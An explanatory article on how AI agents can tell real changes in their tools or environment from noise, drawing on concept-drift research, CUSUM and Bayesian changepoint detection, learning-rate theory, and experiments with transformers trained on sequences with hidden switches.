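# Can AI agents tell a real change in their environment from noise?

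## What is a regime change, and why is it hard to tell from noise?

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that works through a task in steps. It calls a tool, such as a search engine, calendar or database, reads the result and chooses the next step. Some agents run for hours, and their environment can change without notice while they work.

Suppose an AI agent has been arranging meetings all morning. Three calendar tools can do the job, and the agent has settled on one because it kept working. Then two calls in a row fail. The tool may be as reliable as ever, since it always failed now and then, and two failures in a row can happen by chance. Or the service behind it may have changed, so that most calls will fail from now on. The agent should try again in the first case and switch tools in the second, but the error message is the same in both.

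*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gives an agent a library of interchangeable tools. Partway through the session, the reliable tools become unreliable, while their names, descriptions and input formats stay the same. The agent can detect the change only from the successes and failures of its own calls. Two failures are some evidence of a change, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often the tool failed when it was reliable and how often services of this kind break.

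A *regime* is a stretch of time in which the process behind the observations stays the same. A *change point* is the moment when one regime ends and another begins. *Noise* is the random variation within a regime. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) treats every observation as coming from a source, and does not count a random deviation as a change because the source is still the same. For example, a tool that fails one call in ten all day stays in a single regime, and its occasional failures are noise. If it starts to fail nine calls in ten, it has passed a change point. An agent has trouble telling the two apart because it sees only the outcomes, not the source.

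Žliobaitė also excludes predictable change. If a service goes down for maintenance every Sunday at midnight and the agent knows the timetable, there is nothing to detect. Ice cream sales peak every summer, but the start of the peak varies from year to year with the weather, so an agent still has to detect it.

The remaining term, *volatility*, is how often or how strongly the underlying process changes. It is easy to confuse with noise because both make outcomes harder to predict. *Specifying the timescale of early life unpredictability*, a psychology paper, illustrates the difference with a commute. Daily traffic adds noise to travel times, so a sensible commuter averages over many days and ignores any single bad one. When roadworks close the usual road, the average itself changes, and past travel times become a poor guide to future ones.

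Noise and volatility therefore call for opposite responses. *A model for learning* (Piray and Daw, 2021) describes these as changes to the learning rate, which is how far a single new observation should shift an estimate. More volatility is a reason to raise the rate, and more noise is a reason to lower it. A learner who knows neither quantity has to divide each surprise between the two explanations, so underestimating the noise leads to overestimating the volatility, and vice versa. When the underlying value moves, it tends to stay moved for a while, so neighbouring outcomes resemble each other, whereas noise scatters them. Seeing this difference takes a run of observations, and the agent with the broken calendar has only two.

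### The shapes a change can take

Machine learning researchers usually call this *concept drift*, and they classify it by how the new regime replaces the old one. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives everyday examples of each pattern. A sudden change happens at one moment, as when a machine breaks or a pandemic changes what people buy. This kind is the easiest to picture and probably the easiest to detect.

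In a gradual change, the old and new regimes overlap for a time, and the new one slowly takes over. For example, a software provider might move its users to a new version a few per cent at a time. Early on, an agent would meet the new version only occasionally, as an odd failure among many successes. Žliobaitė notes that observations from the new source are easy to mix up with random noise at this stage. In an incremental change, the process instead passes through many intermediate states, each so close to the last that the difference shows only over a long period. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of climate slowly affecting crops. A search index that nobody maintains would behave similarly, returning slightly worse results each month.

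Regimes can also come back. Holiday spending returns every year, and a calendar service that broke at ten may be working again at noon. An agent that discarded everything it knew about the calendar service would then have to learn it again. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) makes the related point that an old search result may become useful again if the agent changes its plan, so age alone does not show that a result is worthless.

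A single outlier is not a change, however extreme it is, according to *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018). But the first observation after a sudden change can look just like an outlier. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, designed a video game that isolates this problem. The player positions a shield to block balls from a hidden cannon. In one version, the cannon keeps the same aim for a while and then swings to a new one, so a ball that lands far from the shield is a good reason to move the shield. In the other version, the aim drifts slowly and an occasional stray ball can land anywhere, so the player should mostly ignore a ball that lands far away. A player who is wrong about which kind of environment they are in will respond wrongly to the same ball, even if they see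 it perfectly well.

Žliobaitė argues that these categories cannot be mutually exclusive, because the speed and frequency of a change are relative to the length of the period being examined. For example, a thirty-second network outage is noise to an agent that works all day, but it is a regime change to an agent with one minute left to finish, because it takes up half of the remaining time.

An agent can also be fooled when the tool stays the same but the requests change. Khan and Sadaoui call this virtual drift. Their example is a weather model that learned from autumn data and now receives winter data, although the laws connecting conditions to weather have not changed. Similarly, a user might start asking an agent for harder things, so the calendar tool fails more often. The change is real, but switching to another calendar tool may not help.

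### Two errors, and one threshold between them

An agent that watches for changes can make two kinds of error: a *false alarm*, where it concludes that something changed when nothing did, and a *missed change*, where it carries on as before after the old regime has ended. In practice, a missed change is often one the agent detects too late. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) introduces the statistical field of the same name, which therefore looks for methods that raise the alarm as soon as possible after a change while keeping false alarms below a set limit.

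The limit is necessary because reducing one of the two errors increases the other. A typical detector keeps a running tally of how much better the recent observations fit a change than no change, and raises an alarm when the tally crosses a threshold. With a low threshold, a few surprising observations are enough, so the detector reacts quickly to a real change. But chance will eventually produce a few surprising observations in a row too. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show this on a stream of numbers whose average shifts by an amount too small to see on a plot. Their detector catches the shift after some delay. A lower threshold would have shortened the delay, but it would also have caused a false alarm long before the shift. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, calls a detector with such a low threshold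 "trigger-happy", and warns equally against trying so hard to avoid false alarms that real changes go unnoticed for a long time.

If a detector already uses its evidence well, adjusting its threshold can reduce false alarms only by missing more real changes, and vice versa. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but collecting it usually takes time. Khan and Sadaoui write that a new pattern has to remain stable for some time before anyone can distinguish it from noise.

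An example from toxicology shows how hard it can be to choose a detector's sensitivity with real data. In *Changepoint detection for identifying stable time periods in historical control data*, Dammann, Vaas and colleagues (2026) wanted to reuse measurements from untreated laboratory rats in old studies, so that new studies would need fewer animals. They had to know how far back the measurements were comparable. A detector that is too sensitive finds change points everywhere and leaves too few usable rats, while one that is too strict groups together rats that lived under different conditions. Dammann and colleagues found that a standard setting was too sensitive because it assumes that observations are independent, and rats from the same study tend to resemble each other. They had an expert choose a setting that gave biologically plausible results.

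Failures may not be independent in the calendar case either. Two failures within the same second may both come from one dropped connection, which makes them little more informative than one failure. It is stronger evidence of a problem with the service if they happen an hour apart.

The right balance between false alarms and missed changes depends on how much harm each would do. After a false alarm, an agent may abandon a good tool for a worse one, discard notes that were still correct, or spend time on unnecessary checks. After a missed change, it may keep calling a dead service or answer confidently from outdated facts. Psychologists call continuing with a choice that was right before a change but no longer is *perseveration*. Rechecking a calendar unnecessarily wastes little time, but acting on an outdated note about a user's allergies could do real harm, so an agent should be quick to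 doubt that kind of note.

### How the problem reaches a language model agent

Deployed agents face environments that change for ordinary reasons. *Position* (2026), a paper on systems that learn by trial and error, lists seasons, ageing hardware, markets and regulations, and adds that the goals people set can change even when everything else stays the same. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) adds human overrides and mid-task updates to the model or its tools. Because agents' observations are often noisy as well, as the same paper stresses, change and noise tend to occur together.

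A language model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned in general. They normally stay fixed while the agent works, so the agent has to get its knowledge of this particular morning and calendar from its *context*. The context is the text the model can read at a given step: the instructions, the conversation so far, and the record of earlier tool calls with their results. Many agents also keep notes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* describes as information that the agent saves outside the context and can load again later.

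*In-context learning* means adapting to the examples and feedback in the context while the model's weights stay unchanged. An agent does a simple version of this when it comes to prefer one calendar tool after a string of successes with it. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) observes that nearly all the theory of in-context learning assumes a context drawn from a single, unchanging task. If the task can change, the model must also detect the change, discount the evidence from before it, and adapt to what came after, all from the same text.

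A regime change is harder for an agent to detect because old evidence stays in its transcript. Many conventional drift detectors work with a classifier that retrains on a window of recent data, dropping the oldest items as new ones come in. An agent's transcript mostly grows. If it contains fifty successful calls to a tool followed by two failures, the tool still looks excellent when every call counts equally. Equal counting is right only when all the calls come from the same regime, and the transcript doesn't mark where one regime ends and another begins.

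Sometimes the transcript contains no trace of the change. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) point out in *When Agent Context Goes Stale* that a tool result shows the state of the environment only at the time of the call. In their example, an agent that maintains an online shop reads a settings file that puts the threshold for free shipping at 100. An edit that the agent does not see then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that the customer must pay for shipping. The answer was reasonable given what the agent had read. To correct it, the agent needed to open the file again, because more careful reasoning about the transcript would not have revealed the change.

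In other cases the context contains both the update and the information it replaced. In *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a user's meal preference changes from gluten-free to Mediterranean. Both statements remain in the conversation, and the model has to work out which one is current. That user states the new preference outright, whereas *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) considers changes that nobody announces. For example, a user says that they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions a leg broken at basketball and asks how to recover. The later message does not mention cycling, but an assistant that then plans a bicycle commute has missed an obvious implication. *STALE* treats the user's situation as a hidden state and each message as partial, noisy evidence of it. The calendar service example has the same structure, except that the evidence there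 is error messages.

An agent that stores notes also has to work out how far a change extends. *RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has saved a user's city, commute and allergies. It relies on the saved city and the user complains. That entry alone may be wrong, or the user may have moved, in which case the commute is probably wrong too but the allergies are presumably unchanged. If the assistant distrusts only the city, it may repeat the mistake with the next entry, but if it distrusts everything, it loses notes that were still good. Kang and colleagues add that a bad outcome may not mean the notes are wrong, since some questions are hard to answer with or without them.

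In all of these cases, a good agent matches its readiness to revise to how changeable its environment is. After two failures, it should keep using a tool that is steady but noisy, but it should probably abandon a service that breaks every few hours. A test in which something always changes can't measure this match, because an agent that drops its tool at every failure would do well on it, despite switching needlessly when nothing has changed. Detecting such an agent requires a *no-change control*, a matched run in which nothing changes, so that every alarm is false. Ye's test includes one. From the same opening stretch, each session branches into a return to a tool that worked earlier, a shift to one that has not been reliable before, and a continuation in which the current tool keeps working.

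## How much evidence does the best possible detector need?

The theory of quickest change detection gives a mathematical answer to how long an agent should keep trying a failing tool, at least when the tool's success rates before and after the change are known. Language model agents do not carry out these calculations unless a programmer builds them in. The theory is still a fair standard for them because it gives the shortest wait that any detector could achieve on the same observations.

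### What one failure is worth

Suppose the calendar tool succeeds on 90% of calls when healthy and on 20% after it breaks. A healthy tool fails on 10% of calls and a broken one on 80%, so a failure is eight times as likely if the tool has broken. This number is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of an observation after a change divided by its probability before the change. A success has a likelihood ratio of 20/90, or about 0.22, so it is evidence against a change and offsets most of the evidence from one failure.

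If the calls are independent, their ratios multiply. Two failures have a combined ratio of 64 and three have 512, while two failures and a success have about 14. For a long record, adding the logarithms of the ratios is easier than multiplying the ratios. Each failure then adds 2.08 to a running sum, and each success subtracts 1.50.

Veeravalli and Banerjee show that this sum tends to fall before the change point and rise after it. While the tool is healthy, most calls succeed and the sum falls by about 1.15 per call on average. After the tool breaks, the sum rises by about 1.36 per call on average. This second figure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the new regime from the old, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the observations come from the new regime. It measures how much evidence of a change an observation provides on average. If the two regimes were identical,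 the divergence would be zero and more observations would not help detect the change.

### Page's running tally

A plain sum reacts too slowly to a break that follows a long good record. After 200 healthy calls the sum stands near −229, and a tool that then broke would have to run for about 170 calls to bring it back to zero. Similarly, fifty old successes in a transcript can make a broken tool look reliable.

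In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a simple remedy, which is never to let the tally fall below zero. After each observation, the rule is

new tally = max(0, old tally + ln(likelihood ratio)),

and the detector raises an alarm when the tally reaches a chosen threshold. Page called the rule CUSUM, for cumulative sum. Resetting at zero amounts to asking, after every call, which starting point for a change would best explain the latest observations, and how strong the case for that starting point is. An earlier method, Walter Shewhart's control chart, judged each measurement alone. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that the chart is simple and still popular, but that it can be very slow to catch small changes because it ignores all the past measurements.

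With the calendar tool, an isolated failure raises the tally to 2.08. The next success lowers it to 0.58 and another returns it to zero, so a healthy tool's occasional failures don't accumulate. With the threshold at 6.9, four failures in a row raise the tally through 2.08, 4.16 and 6.24 to 8.32, triggering the alarm on the fourth call. If a chance success follows the second failure, the tally drops from 4.16 to 2.65 and it takes three more failures to cross the threshold, so the alarm comes on the sixth call.

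The threshold of 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 calls before a false alarm. In this example the average is much higher, because the tally moves in large steps and usually overshoots the threshold.

Page designed CUSUM to be practical and did not prove that it was the best possible rule. Gary Lorden gave the first such proof in 1971. *Beyond boundaries* recounts that "best" was hard to define, because no single rule has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change. Lorden chose a *minimax* criterion, which judges each rule by its worst case. He fixed the average time between false alarms and then measured the average delay for the worst change point, after the worst run of earlier observations. For CUSUM, the worst case is a tally of zero when the change comes, because a higher tally is already closer to triggering the alarm.

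Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches the shortest achievable delay as false alarms become rarer. According to *Quickest Change Detection with a Censoring Sensor in the Minimax Setting* (2014), Moustakides and Ritov later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal at every false-alarm level, meaning that no rule whose false alarms are at least as far apart on average has a shorter worst-case delay.

Some statisticians find Lorden's criterion too pessimistic. Moshe Pollak proposed a milder one that still takes the worst change point but averages over the earlier observations. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe an interpretation by Moustakides in which an adversary chooses when the change happens to make the detector as slow as possible. Under Lorden's criterion the adversary can see the observations, and under Pollak's it cannot. Neither adversary resembles a calendar service, which breaks regardless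 of what any agent has seen. CUSUM still does well under both criteria, since its delay approaches the best possible on Pollak's as well when false alarms are rare.

### The delay law

The optimality results lead to a short formula. When false alarms are rare, the average delay of the best detector is about

ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The numerator is the threshold, and the denominator is how fast the tally climbs after the change. If the agent can tolerate one false alarm per 1,000 calls, the numerator is 6.9, and the delay then depends only on how different the two regimes are.

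| Success rate before | Success rate after | Divergence | Calls to detect, by the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 3.19 | 2 |
| 90% | 20% | 1.36 | 5 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.33 | 21 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.028 | 245 |

In the first three rows, the tool ends up equally unreliable, and only its earlier reliability differs. Detecting the change takes two calls if the tool hardly ever failed before, but about 21 if it already failed four times in ten. If a tool could never fail before the change, the first failure would prove that something had changed. In the last row, reliability falls from 80% to 70%. Failures increase by half, which a user would surely care about, but each call provides only about a fiftieth as much evidence as when reliability falls from 90% to 20%.

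The law is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, but it is already close for the tool whose success rate falls from 90% to 20%. Consider an agent that gives up on the tool after three failures in a row. While the tool still succeeds 90% of the time, such a run occurs by chance about once in 1,110 calls. After the success rate falls to 20%, the run takes 4.8 calls on average, very near the five that the law predicts.

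For the fall from 80% to 70%, the law overestimates the delay at this false-alarm rate. A finer approximation, which treats the tally as moving smoothly, puts the best detector's average delay closer to 90 calls than 245. Veeravalli and Banerjee warn that a related formula can also be a poor estimate unless false alarms are very unlikely. Even 90 calls to one tool is more than many agents make in a session, so an agent that misses a decline of this size has not necessarily made a mistake.

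Because the numerator is a logarithm, the delay grows slowly as false alarms become rarer. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2.3 to the threshold. By the law, that adds about 1.7 calls for the tool that drops to 20% and about 82 for the tool that drops to 70%. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a stream of numbers whose average shifts by one standard deviation. When they tightened the detector to cut the chance of a false alarm from 12% to about six in a million, the average delay rose only from 7 observations to 28.

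The law also holds for observations that depend on one another, under some technical conditions. The average rate at which evidence builds up after the change then replaces the divergence. Calls that fail together because they share one dropped connection add little to that rate, so the delay grows.

### When nobody knows what the new regime will be

CUSUM needs the success rate before and after the change. An agent can often estimate the first from its own record, but it seldom knows in advance how a tool will break, and a wrong guess can make the detector miss the change. If a detector is designed for a fall from 90% to 20%, but the tool's success rate falls only to 70%, three calls in ten fail, each adding 2.08 to the tally, and seven succeed, each subtracting 1.50. The tally falls by about 0.43 per call on average and keeps returning to zero. It would climb steadily only if the failure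 rate exceeded 42%. A detector designed for collapses will therefore usually miss a moderate decline, even one that triples the number of failures.

Veeravalli and Banerjee describe two remedies. One estimates the new success rate from the data, separately for each possible starting point of the change, and uses the best-fitting estimate in the tally. The other averages over all the possible new success rates, using weights chosen in advance. In the limit, both achieve the same first-order delay as a detector that knew the new success rate from the start. But they need more computation, because they have to go back over past observations instead of updating a single running number. Versions that look only at a recent window perform as well in the limit if the window is long enough.

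A third approach is to design for the plausible regime that is hardest to detect. For instance, an operator who considers any success rate below 60% unacceptable might set up CUSUM for a fall to exactly 60%. Under suitable conditions, this also protects against any larger fall. It keeps the simple tally but detects a total collapse more slowly than a detector designed for that case.

### The hazard rate

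The likelihood ratio of 64 measures how much better a break explains the agent's two failures than bad luck does, but what the agent should believe also depends on how common breaks are. The probability that a change occurs at any given step is the *hazard rate*. If one call in 100 brings a break, the odds that the tool has just broken are 1 to 99 before the agent sees the result of a call. Each failure multiplies those odds by eight, so after one failure they are 8 to 99, or a probability of 7%.

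| Failures in a row | Probability of a break, prior odds 1 to 99 | Probability of a break, prior odds 1 to 999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 39% | 6% |
| 3 | 84% | 34% |
| 4 | 98% | 80% |

Two agents with identical transcripts can thus be right to behave differently after two failures. If breaks are ten times rarer, the detector needs roughly one more failure to reach the same confidence. If the third call works, the 39% drops back to 13%.

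The table assumes that any break came just before the first failure, but a break could also have come between the first and second failures. Allowing for this at a hazard rate of 1 in 100 raises the second and third figures in the middle column slightly, to 42% and 86%.

Albert Shiryaev turned this reasoning into a detector. It updates the probability of a change after every observation and raises an alarm when that probability crosses a threshold. If the hazard rate and both regimes are constant and known, no other rule has a shorter average delay for the same probability of a false alarm. In the delay law that Veeravalli and Banerjee give for Shiryaev's detector, the evidence per observation is the divergence plus a small term for the hazard rate, which is about 0.01 when one call in 100 brings a change. This term is negligible next to the divergence of 1.36 for a collapsing tool, but it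 adds more than a third to the evidence in each call for the fall from 80% to 70%. When the observations reveal almost nothing, the best policy is to raise the alarm after a fixed time, much as people replace the batteries in a smoke detector every year without testing them.

### Tracking the time since the last change

Shiryaev's detector is designed for a single change between two known regimes, but an agent may face several changes, each to a new regime. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) handles this case by tracking the *run length*, which is the number of observations since the last change. The method assigns a probability to every possible run length and updates these probabilities after each observation.

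The derivation begins from the fact that a run length can do only two things in one step: grow by one, or drop to zero because a change has occurred. Write r for the run length now, r′ for the run length one step earlier and x for the newest observation. To find the probability of r together with all the data, one adds up the probabilities of every r′ that could have led to it. Two assumptions then simplify each term. The chance of a change depends only on how long the current regime has lasted, and the newest observation depends only on earlier data from the same regime. This leaves a product of three factors:

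P(r, all data) = Σ over r′ of P(r | r′) × P(x | data in run r′) × P(r′, earlier data).

The first factor comes from the hazard rate. The second measures how well the data since the supposed last change predicted the newest observation. The third is the result of the previous step, so the calculation can proceed one observation at a time. Gundersen's step-by-step explanation of the paper, *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, compares this calculation to the forward algorithm for hidden Markov models, a standard way of tracking something that can't be observed directly.

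After each observation, the program multiplies the probability of each run length by how well that run predicted the observation. It moves a fraction of each result, equal to the hazard rate, to run length zero, and the rest to the next run length up. It then divides everything by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. To predict the next observation, the program averages the predictions from all the run lengths, weighting each by its probability.

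The transcript with fifty successes followed by two failures is an example. Suppose the agent considers every success rate equally likely at the start of a regime. If all 52 calls belong to one regime, the probability of the first failure is 1/52, and the probability of the second, given the first, is 2/53. If a new regime began just before the failures, these probabilities are 1/2 and 2/3. The two failures are therefore about 459 times more probable under a new regime. With a hazard rate of 1 in 100, this makes a run length of 2 more probable than a run length of 52 by 4.6 to 1. With a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000, a run length of 52 is still more probable, by about 2 to 1.

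The predicted chance that the next call succeeds is 94% if the current run includes all 52 calls, but 25% if it includes only the last two. A simple success count would give the first prediction, and an agent that responded only to the latest results would be close to the second. Adams and MacKay's method moves between the two as the evidence changes. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, can learn to approximate detectors of this kind.

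Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from the drilling of a well, among other data. The readings jump when the drill passes from one layer of rock to another, and the estimated run length dropped to zero at points that matched the jumps well. Just after each jump, the method's predictions also became less certain, as they should with only a few observations from the new regime. Each update takes more computation as the record gets longer, but a program can keep the work roughly constant by discarding run lengths whose total probability is tiny, say one in 10,000.

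Another advantage over CUSUM is that the run-length probabilities can move back if later observations show that an apparent change was chance. Saatçi, Turner and Rasmussen (2010), in *Gaussian Process Change Point Models*, compared CUSUM with an extended version of Adams and MacKay's method on videos of dancing honey bees, to find when a bee moved from one stage of its dance to the next. CUSUM raised either far too many alarms after a change or none, whereas the extended method matched the labelled changes quite well. The comparison is not entirely even, because the extended method also modelled the smooth movement within each stage, which ordinary CUSUM treats as a series of unrelated points.

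The hazard rate is the probability that a regime ends now, given that it has lasted until now, and it need not be constant. For a login token that expires after exactly an hour, it is zero for 59 minutes and then close to one. Adams and MacKay used constant rates in all their examples and chose the values themselves, such as one change per 250 measurements for the well. Saatçi and colleagues found the method highly sensitive to its settings, and Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010) warn in *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems* that predictions can depend strongly on the assumed hazard rate.

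### Gradual drift and the right learning rate

Some quantities change a little at every step and never jump. For example, an agent might keep an estimate of a search service's response time while the load on the service rises and falls through the day. There is no single change point to find, so the question is which learning rate the agent should use.

The standard solution is the *Kalman filter*, which Piray and Daw take as the starting point for their model. It assumes that the true value shifts by a random amount at each step, with variance v, and that noise with variance s affects each measurement. If w is the variance of the learner's current uncertainty about the true value, the best learning rate for the next observation is

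a = (w + v) ÷ (w + v + s).

After the observation, the uncertainty shrinks to (1 − a)(w + v). Then the true value shifts again and the uncertainty grows by v. If v and s stay the same, the shrinking and the growing eventually balance, and the learning rate settles at a constant value. Setting the uncertainty before and after a full step equal gives a²/(1 − a) = v/s. With W for the ratio v/s, the variance of lasting shocks over that of passing noise, the solution is

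a = 2 ÷ (1 + √(1 + 4/W)).

As W approaches zero, lasting shocks disappear and the best learning rate falls to zero. The learner then averages all its data, so each new measurement counts for less than the one before. The rate rises quickly from zero, and is already almost 0.10 when lasting shocks have only a hundredth of the variance of the noise. When W is 1, lasting shocks and passing noise are equally large and the best rate is 0.62. If the agent expected a response in 200 milliseconds and it took 300, the new estimate should be 262. When W is 16, the rate is 0.94, so the agent should move its estimate almost all the way to the latest measurement. Researchers can compare a forecaster's actual revisions with this formula, and some tests of language models do so.

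A constant learning rate handles sudden changes poorly. After a jump, a learner should revise its estimate a lot at first, then less with each observation as it gathers data on the new regime. Adams and MacKay's method does this automatically, because when the run length is short, the estimate rests on few observations and each new one changes it more.

### When the noise and the hazard rate are both unknown

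The calculations so far assume that the agent is given the hazard rate, or the ratio W. In an unfamiliar environment, it also has to estimate these from the same observations it is trying to interpret. Noise and change both enlarge its prediction errors, so it has to use the order of the errors to tell the two apart.

Two tools can each fail on 20 of 40 calls when only one of them has changed. A noisy tool mixes its successes and failures at random, while a tool that has changed might succeed 20 times and then fail 20 times. In simulations, Piray and Daw found that volatility raised the correlation between successive outcomes and noise lowered it.

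When a value drifts, a learner can use its successive errors to judge whether its learning rate is too low or too high. If the rate is too low, the estimate lags behind the true value and tends to miss on the same side several times in a row, so successive errors are positively correlated. If the rate is too high, the estimate moves too far toward each noisy measurement and then has to come back, so they are negatively correlated. At exactly the rate given by the formula above, successive errors are uncorrelated. In principle, a learner can therefore correct its learning rate without knowing either variance. It needs a lot of data, though, because a correlation estimated from ten errors is mostly noise. Telling a constant value from one where W is 1 probably takes around a hundred observations.

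The hazard rate is harder still to learn, because an agent has to learn it from changes, which are rarer than observations. Wilson and colleagues extended the run-length approach to infer the hazard rate from the data while looking for change points. Clear change points show how often changes come, and a better estimate of the hazard rate makes the doubtful ones easier to judge. Their method can also handle a hazard rate that varies. But an agent that makes 50 calls to a service with a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 will usually see no change, and 50 calls without a change are nearly as likely at 1 in 500, so the agent can learn almost nothing about the rate within one session. It has to get the rate from elsewhere, such as logs of earlier sessions or general knowledge of how often services of that kind break.

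A learner that considers only one of the two explanations, noise or change, makes predictable mistakes. Piray and Daw removed each part of their model in turn. Without the part that estimates noise, the model treated all surprise as a sign of change and raised its learning rate when the noise increased, although it should have lowered it. Without the part that estimates volatility, it attributed real changes to noise and learned more slowly when it should have learned faster.

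Some people show the same two patterns. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, had 2,532 people play an online game in which a hidden bird drops bags of coins and the player moves a bucket to catch them. The bird's movement created volatility and the wind created noise. Each player faced all four combinations of high and low volatility and noise, without being told which was which. On average, players correctly raised their learning rates when volatility was high and lowered them when noise was high. But 349 players clearly raised their learning rates when noise increased, though they responded correctly to volatility. Another 315 clearly lowered theirs when volatility increased, though they responded correctly to noise. By the same strict criteria, 526 handled both correctly, and the rest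 did not fall clearly into any group.

The four-way design makes these mistakes visible. If the experimenters had varied only the volatility, a player who revised heavily in response to everything might have looked merely attentive. Fang and Piray found the same average pattern in a second experiment with 723 people, where each outcome was either a success or a failure. This is closer to the situation of an agent using a tool, because a failed call doesn't show how badly it missed.

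### Why a test needs runs in which nothing changes

A detector can easily do well on detection delay alone. Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that a detector which declares a change before it happens has a delay of zero, and the theory rules this out only by limiting false alarms. It defines the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average time until the detector raises an alarm on a process that never changes.

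The table shows the calculated performance of some simple agents on the tool that falls from 90% to 20%. Each agent switches tools after a fixed number of failures in a row. The last column assumes that, in ordinary use, a real change comes once in 1,000 calls.

| Failures in a row before switching | Average calls to catch the change | Average calls between false alarms | False alarms per real change |
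|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 110 | 9 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 11,110 | 0.09 |

The agent that switches after every failure is by far the fastest to react to a real change. But it also abandons a working tool every ten calls, so 100 of every 101 switches it makes are mistakes. Waiting for a third failure delays the switch after a real change by about three and a half calls but removes more than 99% of the false alarms.

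Suppose a test breaks the tool in every run and counts the agents that switch within five calls. An agent that switches after one failure passes in more than 99.9% of runs, while an agent that waits for three in a row passes in only 72%, so the test ranks the worse agent first. Adding control runs, in which the tool keeps its 90% success rate, reverses the ranking. Over five calls, the first agent switches in 41% of the control runs and the second in 0.3%. Subtracting these rates from the pass rates gives the first agent a margin of 59 percentage points and the second a margin of 71.

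The calls before the change also give some information about false alarms, since any switch there is a mistake. But most tests have few of these calls. With 20 calls before the change, an agent that switches after two failures in a row would switch falsely in only about 16% of runs, so a small test might well miss the problem. To be 95% sure that an agent raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 calls, an evaluator needs about 3,000 calls with no change and no alarms.

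The control runs also need the same noise as the other runs. If the tool never failed in the control, the agent that switches after every failure would never switch, and it would look as steady as the best detector.

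## Can a transformer follow changes in its input?

Unlike CUSUM and the method of Adams and MacKay, a language model has no hand-written rule for detecting changes. It is a transformer trained to predict what comes next in a sequence, and it can respond to changes only in ways it learned in training. To find out what the design can do, some researchers have trained small transformers on sequences with hidden changes. These models come very close to the best possible predictor for the kind of change they trained on. Language models trained on ordinary text also adapt when given such sequences, but it is harder to tell whether they detect a change or just forget old data.

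### How a network can learn to detect changes by predicting

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, trained several kinds of network on strings of zeros and ones. The probability of a one stays fixed within each segment of the string and jumps to a new random value at each hidden switch. After every digit, the network gives a probability for the next digit. Training reduces the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the digit that came next. The loss is 0.11 if the network gave that digit a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%.

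To do well at this procedure, a network has to take switches and hidden sources into account, even though they aren't explicitly part of it. Suppose that half of the training sequences come from a healthy tool that succeeds on 90% of calls and half from a broken one that succeeds on 20%, without labels. Among sequences that begin with a failure, eight in nine come from the broken tool, so the next call succeeds 28% of the time. The average log loss for that call is lowest when the network predicts 28%, which is also the answer Bayes' rule gives, although the network was never told that there are two kinds of tool.

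The general argument is short. Write ξ for the mixture of all the sources that produce training sequences, each weighted by how often it occurs, and ρ for any predictor. Then

average log loss of ρ − average log loss of ξ = D(ξ ‖ ρ),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only if ρ and ξ make the same predictions. The Bayesian predictor is therefore the only one with the lowest possible loss. When the sources contain hidden switches, this predictor has to weigh up where the latest switch probably was, as Adams and MacKay's method does.

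A real network reaches this optimum only if it can represent the Bayesian predictor and training finds it. The argument guarantees neither, so Genewein and colleagues tested both experimentally. They needed patterns of switches for which an exact algorithm exists, and used two. In the first, PTW (partition tree weighting), a string has a 50% chance of a switch at its midpoint. If it has one, each half has a 50% chance of a switch at its own midpoint, and so on. Half of the strings contain no switch, and a string of 256 digits contains four on average. In the second, LIN, a switch can come anywhere, but the hazard rate falls as a segment gets older, from 5% after 10 digits to 0.5% after 100.

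Genewein and colleagues measured *regret*, here the extra log loss compared with a predictor that always knows the true probability. The transformers had almost the same regret as the exact algorithm on 10,000 new strings from the pattern they had trained on. So did the LSTMs, an older design that reads one item at a time and has a fixed-size memory. Only the simplest recurrent network did slightly worse, and only on PTW. When the switches came at regular intervals, the networks learned the schedule and did as well as a reference predictor that was told where each switch was.

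*Learning Source Structure* (2026) cautions that a good average loss alone does not show that a model behaves like a Bayesian predictor. Genewein and colleagues also compared regret at every position in the string, and the match was almost perfect there too.

### What happens when the switches follow a new pattern

The same networks learned to expect the pattern of switches in their training data as well as to detect switches, and they did less well on other patterns. Genewein and colleagues tested them on strings with segment lengths drawn at random between 1 and 256. Networks trained on LIN did about as well as the LIN algorithm, which is no longer optimal on such strings. Networks trained on PTW did slightly better than the PTW algorithm, and the ones that had learned PTW most exactly tended to do worst.

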